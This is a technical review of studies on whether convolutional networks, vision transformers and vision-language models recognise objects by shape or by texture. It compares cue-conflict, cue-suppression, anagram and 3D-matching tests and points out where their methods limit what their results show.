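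The BagNet results give some idea of what the retrained network had learned. A BagNet trained on stylised pictures reached only 10.0% accuracy with 9-pixel squares, so tiny patches were no longer enough. It reached 48.9% with 33-pixel squares, each about a seventh of the picture's width. A square that size can show an eye or a handle but not usually a whole animal, so much of the useful information in the stylised pictures may be local shape.

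The paper's title says that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The results depend on which training scheme is meant.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy (first answer) | Object detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised pictures only | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary pictures again | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

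The detection score measures how well a system that uses the network finds objects and draws boxes around them, and higher is better. Corruption error averages the network's error across 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, snow and compression, and lower is better.

The network with the 81% shape bias, trained only on stylised pictures, lost 16 points of ImageNet accuracy and did not improve on the other two averages. The improvements came from training on both kinds of picture, which also doubled the size of the training set. They may be due as much to the greater variety of pictures as to greater reliance on shape.

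In a separate test with other distortions, the network trained only on stylised pictures beat the standard one on almost all of them, including noise and low contrast, but did worse on blur. In the corruption results, its error fell from 79.8 to 71.2 for one kind of noise but rose from 74.7 to 88.8 for out-of-focus blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had learned to rely on sharp edges, which blur removes. A person who recognises an object by its overall form can usually tolerate some blur, so this weakness is another sign that the network used shape differently from us.

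### Cropping, colour and noise

Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture, treating either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. The fairest comparison used large letters built from small copies of another letter, because the same 26 letters served as both shapes and textures. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn the large letter than the small ones.

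This suggests that the texture bias comes mainly from the training pictures and how they are prepared. The finding may be compatible with the circles and squares result, where the network ignored the arrangement of small elements, although the two seem to conflict. A network could tell many large letters apart by coarse local pieces, such as the corner where two strokes meet.

Standard training uses random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the photograph. A small crop of an elephant may contain a lot of skin but little outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. The network classified 16.3% of images by shape, up from 11.7%, and 41.1% by texture, down from 48.4%. Its accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 76.6% to 70.7%.

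They then randomly altered the training pictures in ways that disturb surfaces more than outlines. Each row of the table adds a change to those in the row above. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet categories.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
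| + distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + changes to more of the pictures | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

From the first row to the last, shape answers rose by about 27 points and texture answers fell by 25. The network named the shape in more than three times as many images, so the score didn't rise only because texture answers fell.

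That still doesn't settle whether the network had become more sensitive to shape. On a cue-conflict image, weakening the texture cue can lead the network to use shape information it had all along, which is the latency problem again. Sketches are a useful check because they contain no misleading texture. Distorting the colours raised sketch accuracy by almost six points. The steps after blur and noise raised the shape bias from 36.1% to 62.2% but sketch accuracy by less than one point. The early changes seem to have helped the network recognise objects without their usual surfaces, while the later ones seem mostly to have changed which cue it followed. Even the early gain may have come simply from the network being used to strange colours, and so coping better with drawings that have none.

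Some kinds of training raised the shape bias almost entirely by reducing texture answers. In one experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to tell whether a picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Many textures look similar at any angle, so they help little with this task. The researchers then kept the learned features and trained only a new final stage to name objects. The resulting network had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on labels throughout. It gave barely more shape answers (14.2% against 13.5%) but far fewer texture answers (29.8% against 48.2%).

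Finally, they trained simple classifiers on the activity of the inner layers of ordinary ImageNet networks to see whether it contained shape information. At the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers, a classifier identified the shape of a cue-conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. For ResNet-50 the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%, and guessing would give 6.25%. Shape became harder to recover in the final stages of both networks. So if a network mislabels a cat with elephant skin, that is poor evidence that its inner layers contain no information about the cat's shape. But the classifiers may have relied on local shape, so this doesn't contradict the claim that the networks don't use an object's overall shape.

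### Training modelled on infant vision

Babies' sight is blurry, low in contrast and nearly colourless at first, and its sharpness, contrast and colour improve over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, built a training schedule from published measurements of these changes between birth and age 25. The network trains on heavily degraded pictures at first and on clearer ones as it "ages". One pass through the training pictures represents one, two or four months of life.

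The amount of blur is based on measured eyesight. A person with 20/600 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight sees from 600 feet. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the researchers' formula converts 20/600 vision to a blur with a standard deviation of about nine pixels. Each picture is also a weighted mix of its grey and full-colour versions, with more weight on colour as age increases.

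The contrast step is less familiar. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the large light and dark areas to fine ones that carry detail. The schedule deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold:

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1).

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern in the picture, t is the simulated age in months, and C is the measured contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set how severe the loss is at birth and how quickly it fades. If β is 0.0001 and C is close to 0, a newborn's picture loses every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. This tends to remove faint surface detail and keep large, high-contrast forms.

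The researchers trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, its shape bias was 0.34 and its accuracy 63.0%. The mildest schedule raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. The middle schedule reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the most severe reached 0.90, about the level of four-year-old children on the same test. These shape-bias scores are medians across the 16 categories, so they aren't strictly comparable with the pooled percentages from the earlier studies. The middle schedule also raised the shape bias of all eight other network designs the researchers tried.

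Of the three changes, contrast had the largest effect on shape bias. Training with only the contrast changes gave a shape bias of 0.73, against 0.41 with only the blur and 0.85 with all three changes, though each figure comes from a single training run. When the researchers shuffled the same degradations randomly through training instead of improving the network's vision with age, the network gave fewer shape answers and more texture answers.

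Lu and colleagues also tested shape recognition with IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene such as a forest or market form the outline of an object such as a cat or teapot. No single part of the picture looks like the object, so a network has to combine information from a wide area to recognise it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Named the hidden shape | Named the scene |
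|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 8.71% | About 60% |
| Mildest infant schedule | 16.43% | 46.32% |
| Most severe infant schedule | 36.21% | 20.07% |

The most severe schedule roughly quadrupled the share of shapes recognised, though the network still missed nearly two thirds of them. This increase is better evidence of greater shape sensitivity than the cue-conflict score alone, but here too, some of the gain may have come from the network giving fewer scene answers.

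A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred pictures named only 14.32% of the hidden shapes, despite its high shape bias on cue-conflict images. Lu and colleagues conclude that a high score on those images doesn't necessarily mean that a network processes shape. The infant schedule also avoided the weakness with blur. As the researchers blurred the test pictures more, the accuracy of the network trained on the middle schedule fell roughly as people's did, while the ordinary network's dropped sharply. Early training on blurred pictures would help with this directly, regardless of its effect on shape processing.

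## Why later studies disagree about texture bias

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether convolutional networks favour texture over shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports cue-conflict results in which standard vision encoders mostly follow texture. Burgert and colleagues say in their title that convolutional networks are not biased towards texture. Kim and colleagues find that an ordinary ResNet-50 recognises shape and texture almost equally well. Most of these findings are compatible, because the studies used different pictures or tasks, or measured different things. Some researchers now run several tests on the same networks. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, tests versions of ResNet-34 on both cue-conflict images and shuffled patches.

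### Texture outside the object

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) measured how much the textured background in the images of Geirhos and colleagues affects the result. They covered everything outside the object's silhouette with a white mask at six opacities, from fully transparent (the original image) to solid white.

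They also replaced naming with matching, to bring the task closer to the experiments with children. In each trial, a network processed three pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin, a second picture with the same cat shape, and a third with the same elephant skin. They used cosine similarity to compare the network's activity just before its output layer. If the first picture was closer to the one with the same shape, they counted a shape decision, and otherwise a texture decision, so every trial counted towards the score.

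On the original images, an ordinary ResNet-50 made shape decisions in 2% of trials. As the background faded, the share of shape decisions rose in every model. With a plain white background, the ordinary ResNet-50 slightly favoured shape. A convolutional network trained on head-camera video from one child chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels, by a method called DINO, did so in nearly 100%. The researchers also scored the label-trained models with the original naming procedure and found a very similar pattern, so the new task doesn't explain the rise.

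In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 86 models and again found large increases. Removing the background texture from the test raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did.

So part of the original texture bias came from the background. It is hard to tell how much, because masking the background in white both removes texture that competes with the shape and gives the object a sharp outline that style transfer had blurred. An experimenter could separate these effects by drawing a thin white line around the object and leaving the background textured.

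The matching task has its own weakness, because the two pictures with the same shape always came from one photograph and showed the object in the same pose. Even an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights favoured shape on every version of the images. Tartaglini and colleagues tested whether this happened because the outlines lined up exactly. When they moved the objects to random positions, the scores varied more, but all the models still chose shape more than half the time. Exact overlap therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the models still only had to match two copies of the same outline.

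Their last experiment gives clearer evidence. They combined 16 simple, unfamiliar shapes with 16 textures and placed them at random positions on a white background. The untrained ResNet-50's shape bias was now at chance and the trained one's was above it, so some of what the model learned about shape in training carried over to new objects. But shape bias was generally lower than with familiar objects, and some models showed a texture bias when the shapes were large.

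These results don't explain why people chose shape 96% of the time even when the texture covered the background. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the answer icons may have influenced people, or that networks have trouble separating an object from a busy background. Burgert and colleagues' experiment with written names can't show whether the icons mattered, because it didn't include cue-conflict images.

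### Shading and attached shadows

Silhouettes leave out most of an object's three-dimensional form. Nicholas Baker, who led the 2018 study of glass figurines, later worked with another group to test whether restoring that form would help networks recognise shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Baker, Cutler and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, describes 120,000 images made from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models. The researchers gave each object a different texture and rendered it from many viewpoints. Some images included shading and attached shadows, the dark areas on the sides of an object that face away from the light. Others had only the outline.

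People and several networks classified the images by shape and by texture. People were much better than any network at naming the shape, but the gap was smaller when the images included shading. Tests that use flat, filled silhouettes therefore probably exaggerate a real difference between people and networks.

Shading helped people mainly when they saw an object from an unusual angle, and it helped networks most with ordinary views. The researchers argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern. That may be right, but the same result could arise if people already recognised nearly every ordinary view from its outline and had little room to improve. Networks may also have done so badly on unusual views that shading couldn't help. The abstract gives no accuracy figures that would rule this out.

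### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert and colleagues suppressed cues instead of putting them in conflict. They chose 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, and made four altered versions of each photograph. They cut it into nine squares and shuffled them to disrupt global shape, and did the same with 36 squares to disrupt local shape. They removed colour by turning the picture grey. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so keeps strong edges. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each, and no one saw the same photograph twice.

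The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and some of the convolutional networks kept.

| | Nine squares | 36 squares | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
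| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when images were cut into 36 squares and shuffled than when they were smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the original cue-conflict result may have reflected that dependence instead of a texture bias.

By the researchers' own measures, the filter left 52% of the texture, while the shuffle into 36 squares left only 18% of the shape. Jiang and colleagues' objection that nothing makes a blur and a spatial distortion equally severe therefore applies here. ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy with about half the measured texture gone, but it might have lost much more if the rest had been removed. The researchers acknowledge that visible texture can remain after filtering.

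Shuffling small squares damages some textures as well as local shape. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each of the 36 squares is about 37 pixels across, so the cuts break up any texture with large elements, such as a giraffe's patches. Shuffling also creates new edges wherever two squares meet. The texture measure couldn't detect this added detail, because its formula caps the score at 1.

To test the effect of those edges, Burgert and colleagues copied the grid lines from shuffled pictures onto the unshuffled originals. With 64 squares, the lines alone lowered the score of the ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.54, compared with 0.07 for the full shuffle. With 16 squares, the scores were 0.81 and 0.55. The researchers correctly say that the lines don't explain the whole loss, but the lines seem to account for perhaps 40% to 50% of it. Part of the lines' effect is still an effect on shape, because they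 also interrupt contours.

The choice of photographs matters too. Most were those that a standard ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such pictures probably contain several good cues, so losing one does less harm. When the researchers used ImageNet's full list of 1,000 categories, the average category kept only 62% of its accuracy after smoothing, down from 80% in the selected set. The figure for shuffling hardly changed, at 24%. The full list also contains many similar dog breeds that differ mainly in their coats, which may explain part of the drop after smoothing. Even so, 88% of the categories lost more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing. Zebra, corn and stone wall were among the categories least affected by shuffling, as one would expect if a network recognises them by texture.

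The ordinary ResNet-50 may also have depended less on texture than the networks in earlier studies. Burgert and colleagues trained it on crops that covered at least 30% of each photograph, while the usual minimum is 8%, and Hermann and colleagues found that larger crops raise shape bias.

The improvement from modern training needs similar caution. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the training must have caused the rise from 28% to 62%. But the modern version was trained on pictures with a rectangle missing or with part of another photograph pasted in, which could make a network better at recognising objects in cut-up pictures without changing how it uses shape. Burgert and colleagues mention this possibility themselves.

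They also removed two cues at once from everyday photographs, aiming to leave only shape, texture or colour. Accuracy was highest with shape, lower with texture, and close to zero with colour. This supports their ranking, although the pictures meant to preserve only shape still contained a good deal of texture.

The experiment shows that an ordinary ResNet-50 can recognise most everyday objects in clear photographs even when much of their fine surface detail is removed. This is evidence that such networks don't rely only on texture, but it doesn't show that a network will classify by shape when shape and texture indicate different objects.

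### Medical and satellite images

The same edits gave a different ranking outside everyday photography. Burgert and colleagues trained separate ResNet-50 models on five medical image collections and five collections of satellite and aerial images. Turning the pictures grey greatly reduced performance on most of the medical collections, presumably because colour matters in images of skin and stained tissue. Chest X-rays were an exception because they have no colour. Smoothing the texture reduced performance more for the satellite and aerial models than for the others, probably because fields and residential areas are recognisable mainly by their surface patterns.

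Comparing one edit across several domains is safer than comparing different edits within one domain, because the filter's settings stay the same. The filter can still destroy more information in some images than in others. An aerial photograph of houses has much finer detail than a close-up of a dog, so the same smoothing may remove objects the model needs.

Earlier training also had an effect. Satellite and aerial models that started from a network already trained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less from removing texture or colour, and up to 7% more from shuffling. So it makes little sense to ask what convolutional networks in general rely on without saying what they learned to recognise.

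### Whether anyone can recognise the cues

A conflict test is fair only if both cues are recognisable. Kim and colleagues checked this by asking 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in Geirhos and colleagues' images. Another 66 people named the cues in REFINED-BIAS, a new set of 6,000 source photographs in 20 categories.

For each shape picture in REFINED-BIAS, the researchers blurred the inside of the object to suppress its texture, then drew the remaining contours in white on black. For each texture picture, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them without leaving a visible grid. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture, and removed unsatisfactory pictures by hand.

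| | Agreement between raters (kappa) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict, shape | 0.73 | 78% |
| Cue-conflict, texture | 0.29 | 42% |
| REFINED-BIAS, shape | 0.98 | 99% |
| REFINED-BIAS, texture | 0.80 | 87% |

People evidently found many of the borrowed textures hard to identify. This makes it more likely that those told to ignore the shape still gave shape answers partly because they couldn't identify the texture. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the cue-conflict raters had to separate two cues in one picture, while the REFINED-BIAS raters saw only one cue. Some of the difference comes from the conflict between cues, which better pictures wouldn't remove.

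Kim and colleagues also found that style transfer doesn't cleanly separate texture from shape. They ranked categories by how often networks recognised the borrowed texture, and this ranking partly matched the ranking for pictures that contained only shape. That would happen if pieces of shape had been transferred along with the texture, as with the fragments of clock face described earlier.

People and networks saw the same images, but people found the shape easier to name than the texture, while networks found the texture easier. Poor image quality doesn't account for this difference, though it does make the exact scores unreliable. The difference might be larger or smaller with clearer cues.

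### When the score and the ability move apart

Kim and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 under different kinds of training support their objection to ratio scores, because shape bias and the ability to recognise shape can move in opposite directions. The sensitivity scores are mean reciprocal ranks on the REFINED-BIAS images.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
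|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Blended, cut and recoloured pictures | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Stylised and ordinary pictures | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Adversarial training uses pictures with small changes designed to make the network fail. Strong adversarial training raised a network's shape bias from 0.22 to 0.74 but made it worse at recognising contours. Training on blended, cut and recoloured pictures made the network much better at recognising contours and slightly lowered its shape bias. Ranking these networks by shape bias would therefore put the one with the lowest shape sensitivity first.

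The sensitivity scores also have limits. White lines on black look very different from a photograph, and a network trained on strangely coloured pictures may simply cope better with such unusual images. That could explain some of the rise from 0.56 to 0.85.

Restricting the labels a network can choose from also changes its bias score. When Kim and colleagues let the ordinary network use all its labels, its shape bias fell from 0.22 to just under 0.20, while the adversarially trained network's rose from 0.74 to 0.90. The restricted list had pulled both scores towards 0.5. That would happen if the networks sometimes recognised neither the shape nor the texture and had to pick a category anyway, since guesses are equally likely to match either.

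The problem with ratios may also explain a disagreement about whether shape bias helps accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that, among 32 differently trained versions of ResNet-50, those with more texture bias were more accurate on ImageNet, while the reverse was true across different network designs. Twelve of the 32 versions had adversarial training, which tends to raise shape bias and lower accuracy, so they may account for much of the ResNet-50 result. When the researchers used sensitivity instead, better recognition of either cue went with higher accuracy across the 32 versions.

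Kim and colleagues nevertheless claim that REFINED-BIAS also measures preference, which they calculate by dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 0.5, which they take as evidence that it has no strong texture bias. But each REFINED-BIAS picture shows only one cue, so the two never conflict, and a network equally sensitive to both could still strongly prefer one when they do. The score also depends on the pictures, because shape sensitivity is measured on objects such as hourglasses and texture sensitivity on others such as strawberries. Easier shapes or harder textures would raise the score.

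Their validation has a similar difficulty. They judged each test by whether it showed more shape preference after training methods they expected to increase it. REFINED-BIAS passed, while the tests of Tartaglini and colleagues and of Burgert and colleagues did not. But such tests are supposed to help establish whether those training methods increase the use of shape. The comparison also used only three networks for some methods. When Kim and colleagues used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the shape-focused methods had a statistically significant effect. REFINED-BIAS is a good test of whether a network can recognise clear examples of each cue, but it doesn't replace a conflict test.

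### The arrangement of parts

A network can recognise contours from small pieces, as VGG-19 seemed to do with scrambled silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues' nine-square shuffle doesn't test this well, because people also kept 97% of their accuracy. In many photographs, one large square shows enough of a dog to identify it, wherever the shuffle puts that square.

Doshi and colleagues solved this problem with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. An image generator makes each pair, starting from noise. At each step, it estimates how to make one arrangement look more like a wolf and the other more like an elephant, then combines the two estimates so that the pieces gradually fit both animals.

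The researchers made 72 pairs of pictures from nine kinds of animal. A model scores a point only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly. A model that ignores the arrangement would give both pictures the same name, so it could never score. Random guessing would succeed for one pair in 81, or 1.2%.

An ordinary ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right (16.7%). This is well above chance, so it makes some use of how parts fit together, but much less than the best models, which came close to human scores. A vision transformer trained on labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with text, scored 77.8%. The two transformers had similar ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%), so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to this ability.

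BagNets, which are limited to small squares of the picture, scored only between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the new edges where pieces meet don't seem to be enough to reveal the answer.

Doshi and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity across pictures. In every layer of ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar activity than two wolves made from different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring transformer, the early layers responded mainly to the pieces and the later layers mainly to the animal. The researchers also limited which patches could exchange information in individual layers of DINOv2, another high-scoring transformer. Its score fell sharply when patches in the middle layers could use only their close neighbours, but hardly changed when they could use only distant patches.

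Training on stylised pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias greatly but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all 86 models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64. The result for adversarial training agrees with Kim and colleagues, who found that it didn't improve shape sensitivity, so two different tests suggest that its high shape bias is misleading. Kim and colleagues did find that training on stylised pictures improved recognition of contours. Both results make sense if the network learned to recognise more local pieces of contour but not how whole objects fit together, as the tests of BagNets on stylised pictures also suggested.

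An important weakness of the anagrams is that they look like paintings in black on grey. Models such as SigLIP learned from huge collections of web images, which probably included many paintings, while the ordinary ResNet-50 learned almost entirely from photographs. Part of ResNet-50's low score may therefore be due to a domain shift. Testing each model on ordinary paintings of the same nine animals would show how large that part is.

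### Which findings contradict each other

The clearest contradiction is between Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, who disagree about which cue convolutional networks rely on. The evidence here doesn't settle the question. It would help to adjust the edits so that each removes the same amount of information useful for telling the categories apart, then compare how much each edit impairs recognition.

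Geirhos et al. and Tartaglini et al. both test whether networks prefer texture or shape, but they use different images. Their results conflict only if texture bias is a fixed property of a network. If it depends on how much of each cue a picture contains, an ordinary ResNet-50 can favour texture when texture fills the picture and slightly favour shape when it doesn't.

The other studies mostly answer different questions, as the table shows.

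| Study | What it measures | Answer for convolutional networks | Does it contradict the original texture bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Preference, with texture across the whole picture | Ordinary networks favour texture | This is the original result |
| Tartaglini and colleagues | Preference, with texture only on the object | An ordinary ResNet-50 slightly favours shape | Only if the bias is supposed to hold for any background |
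| Baker and colleagues, 2026 | Sensitivity to each cue while the other conflicts | Worse than people at shape, with a smaller gap when shading is present | No, but it suggests that flat images exaggerate the gap |
| Burgert and colleagues | Reliance | Local shape matters more than texture | No, but it contradicts Jiang and colleagues on reliance |
| Kim and colleagues | Sensitivity to each cue alone | An ordinary ResNet-50 recognises both about equally well | No, because the cues never compete |
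| Doshi and colleagues | Sensitivity to the arrangement of parts | Low for an ordinary ResNet-50, though above chance | No |

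## What tests of transformers and vision-language models found

Most of the results so far concern convolutional networks. Vision transformers and vision-language models usually have a higher shape bias than these networks, but they are worse than people at matching a shape across different surfaces, especially when the object is also rotated.

### Shape bias in transformers and CLIP

In their review of earlier work, Gavrikov and colleagues report that vision transformers favour shape more than convolutional networks do, even without special training. Training a transformer to match pictures with captions, as CLIP does, raised its shape bias further, but didn't do so for convolutional networks. On the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, the CLIP model ViT-L/14 has a shape bias of about 60%, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 96% for people.

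It's hard to tell what made the difference, because CLIP learned from captions but also from a far larger and more varied collection of pictures than ImageNet. Some separate evidence suggests that language helps. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, encoders trained with language guidance gave more shape answers than standard encoders on a cue-conflict version of TinyImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet. But the convolutional versions of CLIP also learned from captions, so captions alone can't be enough.

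According to Gavrikov and colleagues, the only models that had reached the human level were image generators used as classifiers. To classify a picture, the experimenter adds noise to it and has the generator remove the noise once for each candidate label, such as "cat" or "elephant". The label that produces the most accurate result is the answer. Noise hides fine surface detail before it hides an outline, which may be one reason these models favour shape.

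### Shape bias in conversational models

Gavrikov and colleagues then tested conversational models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, Qwen-VL Max and several versions of LLaVA and InternVL. Each model did the multiple-choice and description tasks outlined earlier, using the cue-conflict images.

| | Choosing an option | Describing the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Average shape bias | 61.6% | 63.9% |
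| Range across most models | 52.9% to 73.8% | 54.1% to 73.2% |
| Average cue accuracy | 78.9% | 71.0% |

The models preferred shape in both tasks, though much less than people do. Their shape bias was slightly higher when describing pictures than when choosing, but multiplying the averages suggests that they named the shape less often, for about 45% of pictures compared with 49%. Many descriptions were too general to match either category.

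The ranges also leave out some weaker results. At least one model had a shape bias of only 38.2% in its descriptions. Most of the models that couldn't follow the multiple-choice instructions had a strong texture bias when describing pictures, so including them would probably have lowered the multiple-choice scores.

Gavrikov and colleagues argue that combining vision with language changes how a model uses visual cues. To test this, they compared 11 conversational models with those models' own image encoders, which classified the same pictures by matching them to category names. The conversational model's shape bias was higher in five cases and lower in six. The differences ranged from 7.4 points above the encoder's score to 9.5 points below it and averaged almost exactly zero. Only four were statistically significant, two in each direction. Adding a language model can therefore change a particular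 system's shape bias, but these results give no reason to expect an increase in general.

The error consistency between each model and its encoder was at most 0.787. The researchers take this to mean that at least 20% of decisions could differ, but this overlooks the measure's correction for chance agreement. If the model and encoder in the closest pair each name the shape for about half the pictures, a value of 0.787 means that only one of them names it for about 11% of the pictures.

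The researchers could read the option probabilities of three models, which usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable options were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of pictures. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the language model effectively discards the other cue. That may be too strong, because a model can put almost all its probability on one answer and still have information about the alternative, which a different question could reveal.

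A model that prefers shape on these images may still miss a less obvious shape. In 2024, vision-language models tested on the hidden shapes of IllusionBench tended to name the scene or texture instead. Showing them a few solved examples didn't consistently help. Further training did help CLIP models, which learned features that carried over to new kinds of scene, so their design doesn't prevent them from recognising hidden shapes.

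### What an instruction can change

Gavrikov and colleagues tried prompts that favoured one cue, such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." They also replaced the words "shape" and "texture" with synonyms, and had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the shape bias and accuracy from earlier prompts as feedback.

Changing the prompt varied the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 from 49% to 72%, with little change in cue accuracy. Instructions to use texture generally had a larger effect than instructions to use shape, probably because the models already tended to use shape with the neutral prompt. The larger InternVL-Chat 1.2+ was no easier to steer.

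The prompt search used the same images as the final test, so the best prompts may work less well on new images. Even so, rewording the prompt changed one model's score by 23.3 points, while the main range across models with the same wording was 20.9 points. If two models are tested with different prompts, a difference in their scores could therefore come from the wording rather than from how well they recognise objects.

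The wording of the question also makes a low score harder to interpret. If the experimenter asks which category the texture belongs to, "elephant" is the correct answer for a cat with elephant skin, so giving that answer doesn't necessarily mean the model's vision has got worse. A neutral question measures which cue the model relies on by default, while a specific question measures whether it can report the cue requested.

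If a model answers "cat" to the neutral question and "elephant" to the texture question, information about both cues must have reached the language model. This checks the latency problem more directly than looking at low probabilities does. It has to be done for each picture, because a change in the average score doesn't show which pictures received both correct answers.

When an instruction doesn't change the model's answer, the result is less informative, because the model may lack information about the requested cue or may not follow the instruction. Kim and colleagues also found that shapes had leaked into the textures, so even a model that follows the instruction could use shape to answer the texture question. People still had a shape bias of about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape, down from 96%, a change similar in size to InternVL's full range.

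Gavrikov and colleagues repeated the prompt search with 1,200 pictures that combined the coarse light-and-dark pattern of one object with the fine detail of another. InternVL-Chat 1.1 followed the coarse pattern in 34.5% of its correct answers under the neutral prompt, and in 32.9% to 38.6% under the selected prompts. This effect is much smaller than the one for shape and texture. Perhaps captions teach models what "shape" and "texture" mean but rarely describe coarse and fine detail.

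### Matching an object in a new material

Tests on rendered objects are closer to surface substitution than tests on cue-conflict images, which change more than an object's surface. In *Do large language vision models understand 3D shapes?*, Eppel (2024) showed models a picture with four panels and asked which of panels B, C and D contained the same 3D shape as panel A. Eppel rendered objects from Objaverse, a large collection of 3D models, using materials from a set of 60,000 and lighting from 600 panoramic scenes. Each test used 1,000 pictures, and random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

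Eppel could change the object's orientation, material or setting (including the light) while keeping the rest the same. The table shows the share of correct matches.

| What changed for the matching object | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 82% |
| Setting | 100% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 72% |
| Orientation, with each object in its own surface | 100% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 65% |
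| Orientation, with all objects in one material | 98% | 89% | 87% | 82% | 51% |
| Material | 98% | 96% | 93% | 88% | 56% |
| Orientation and material | 98% | 85% | 83% | 74% | 45% |
| Orientation, material and setting | 97% | 82% | 81% | 69% | 44% |

Llama 3.2 failed to match 18% of identical pictures, so some of its errors must have come from difficulty with the task itself. The other models did not have this problem.

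Changing only the material reduced these stronger models' performance only slightly. But the object stayed in the same pose, so a model could match its outline without understanding its 3D shape. When only the orientation changed, a model could match the object's colour or texture instead. Changing both material and orientation removed both shortcuts. GPT-4o's score fell by 4 points when only the material changed, 3 when only the orientation changed, and 15 when both changed.

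The results for turned objects also separate two effects of the surface. When all the objects got the same material, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97% to 89%, because the surface no longer indicated which object was the match. When the matching object then got a different material, accuracy fell further, to 85%. The first drop was larger for every model in the study, so losing a helpful surface seems to have reduced accuracy more than adding a conflicting one.

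Some of that loss may also have come from materials that hid the object's inner edges. This probably wasn't a serious problem, since people lost only 2 points, but details that people can still see might be too faint for a model.

The wording of the prompt also changed accuracy, by up to 8%, and a short question worked better than a detailed one that listed the possible changes. Eppel reports the results for the best prompts. When a model did not choose an option because it found no match, he repeated the question more assertively. Both practices favour the models, so poor wording is unlikely to explain why they did worse than people.

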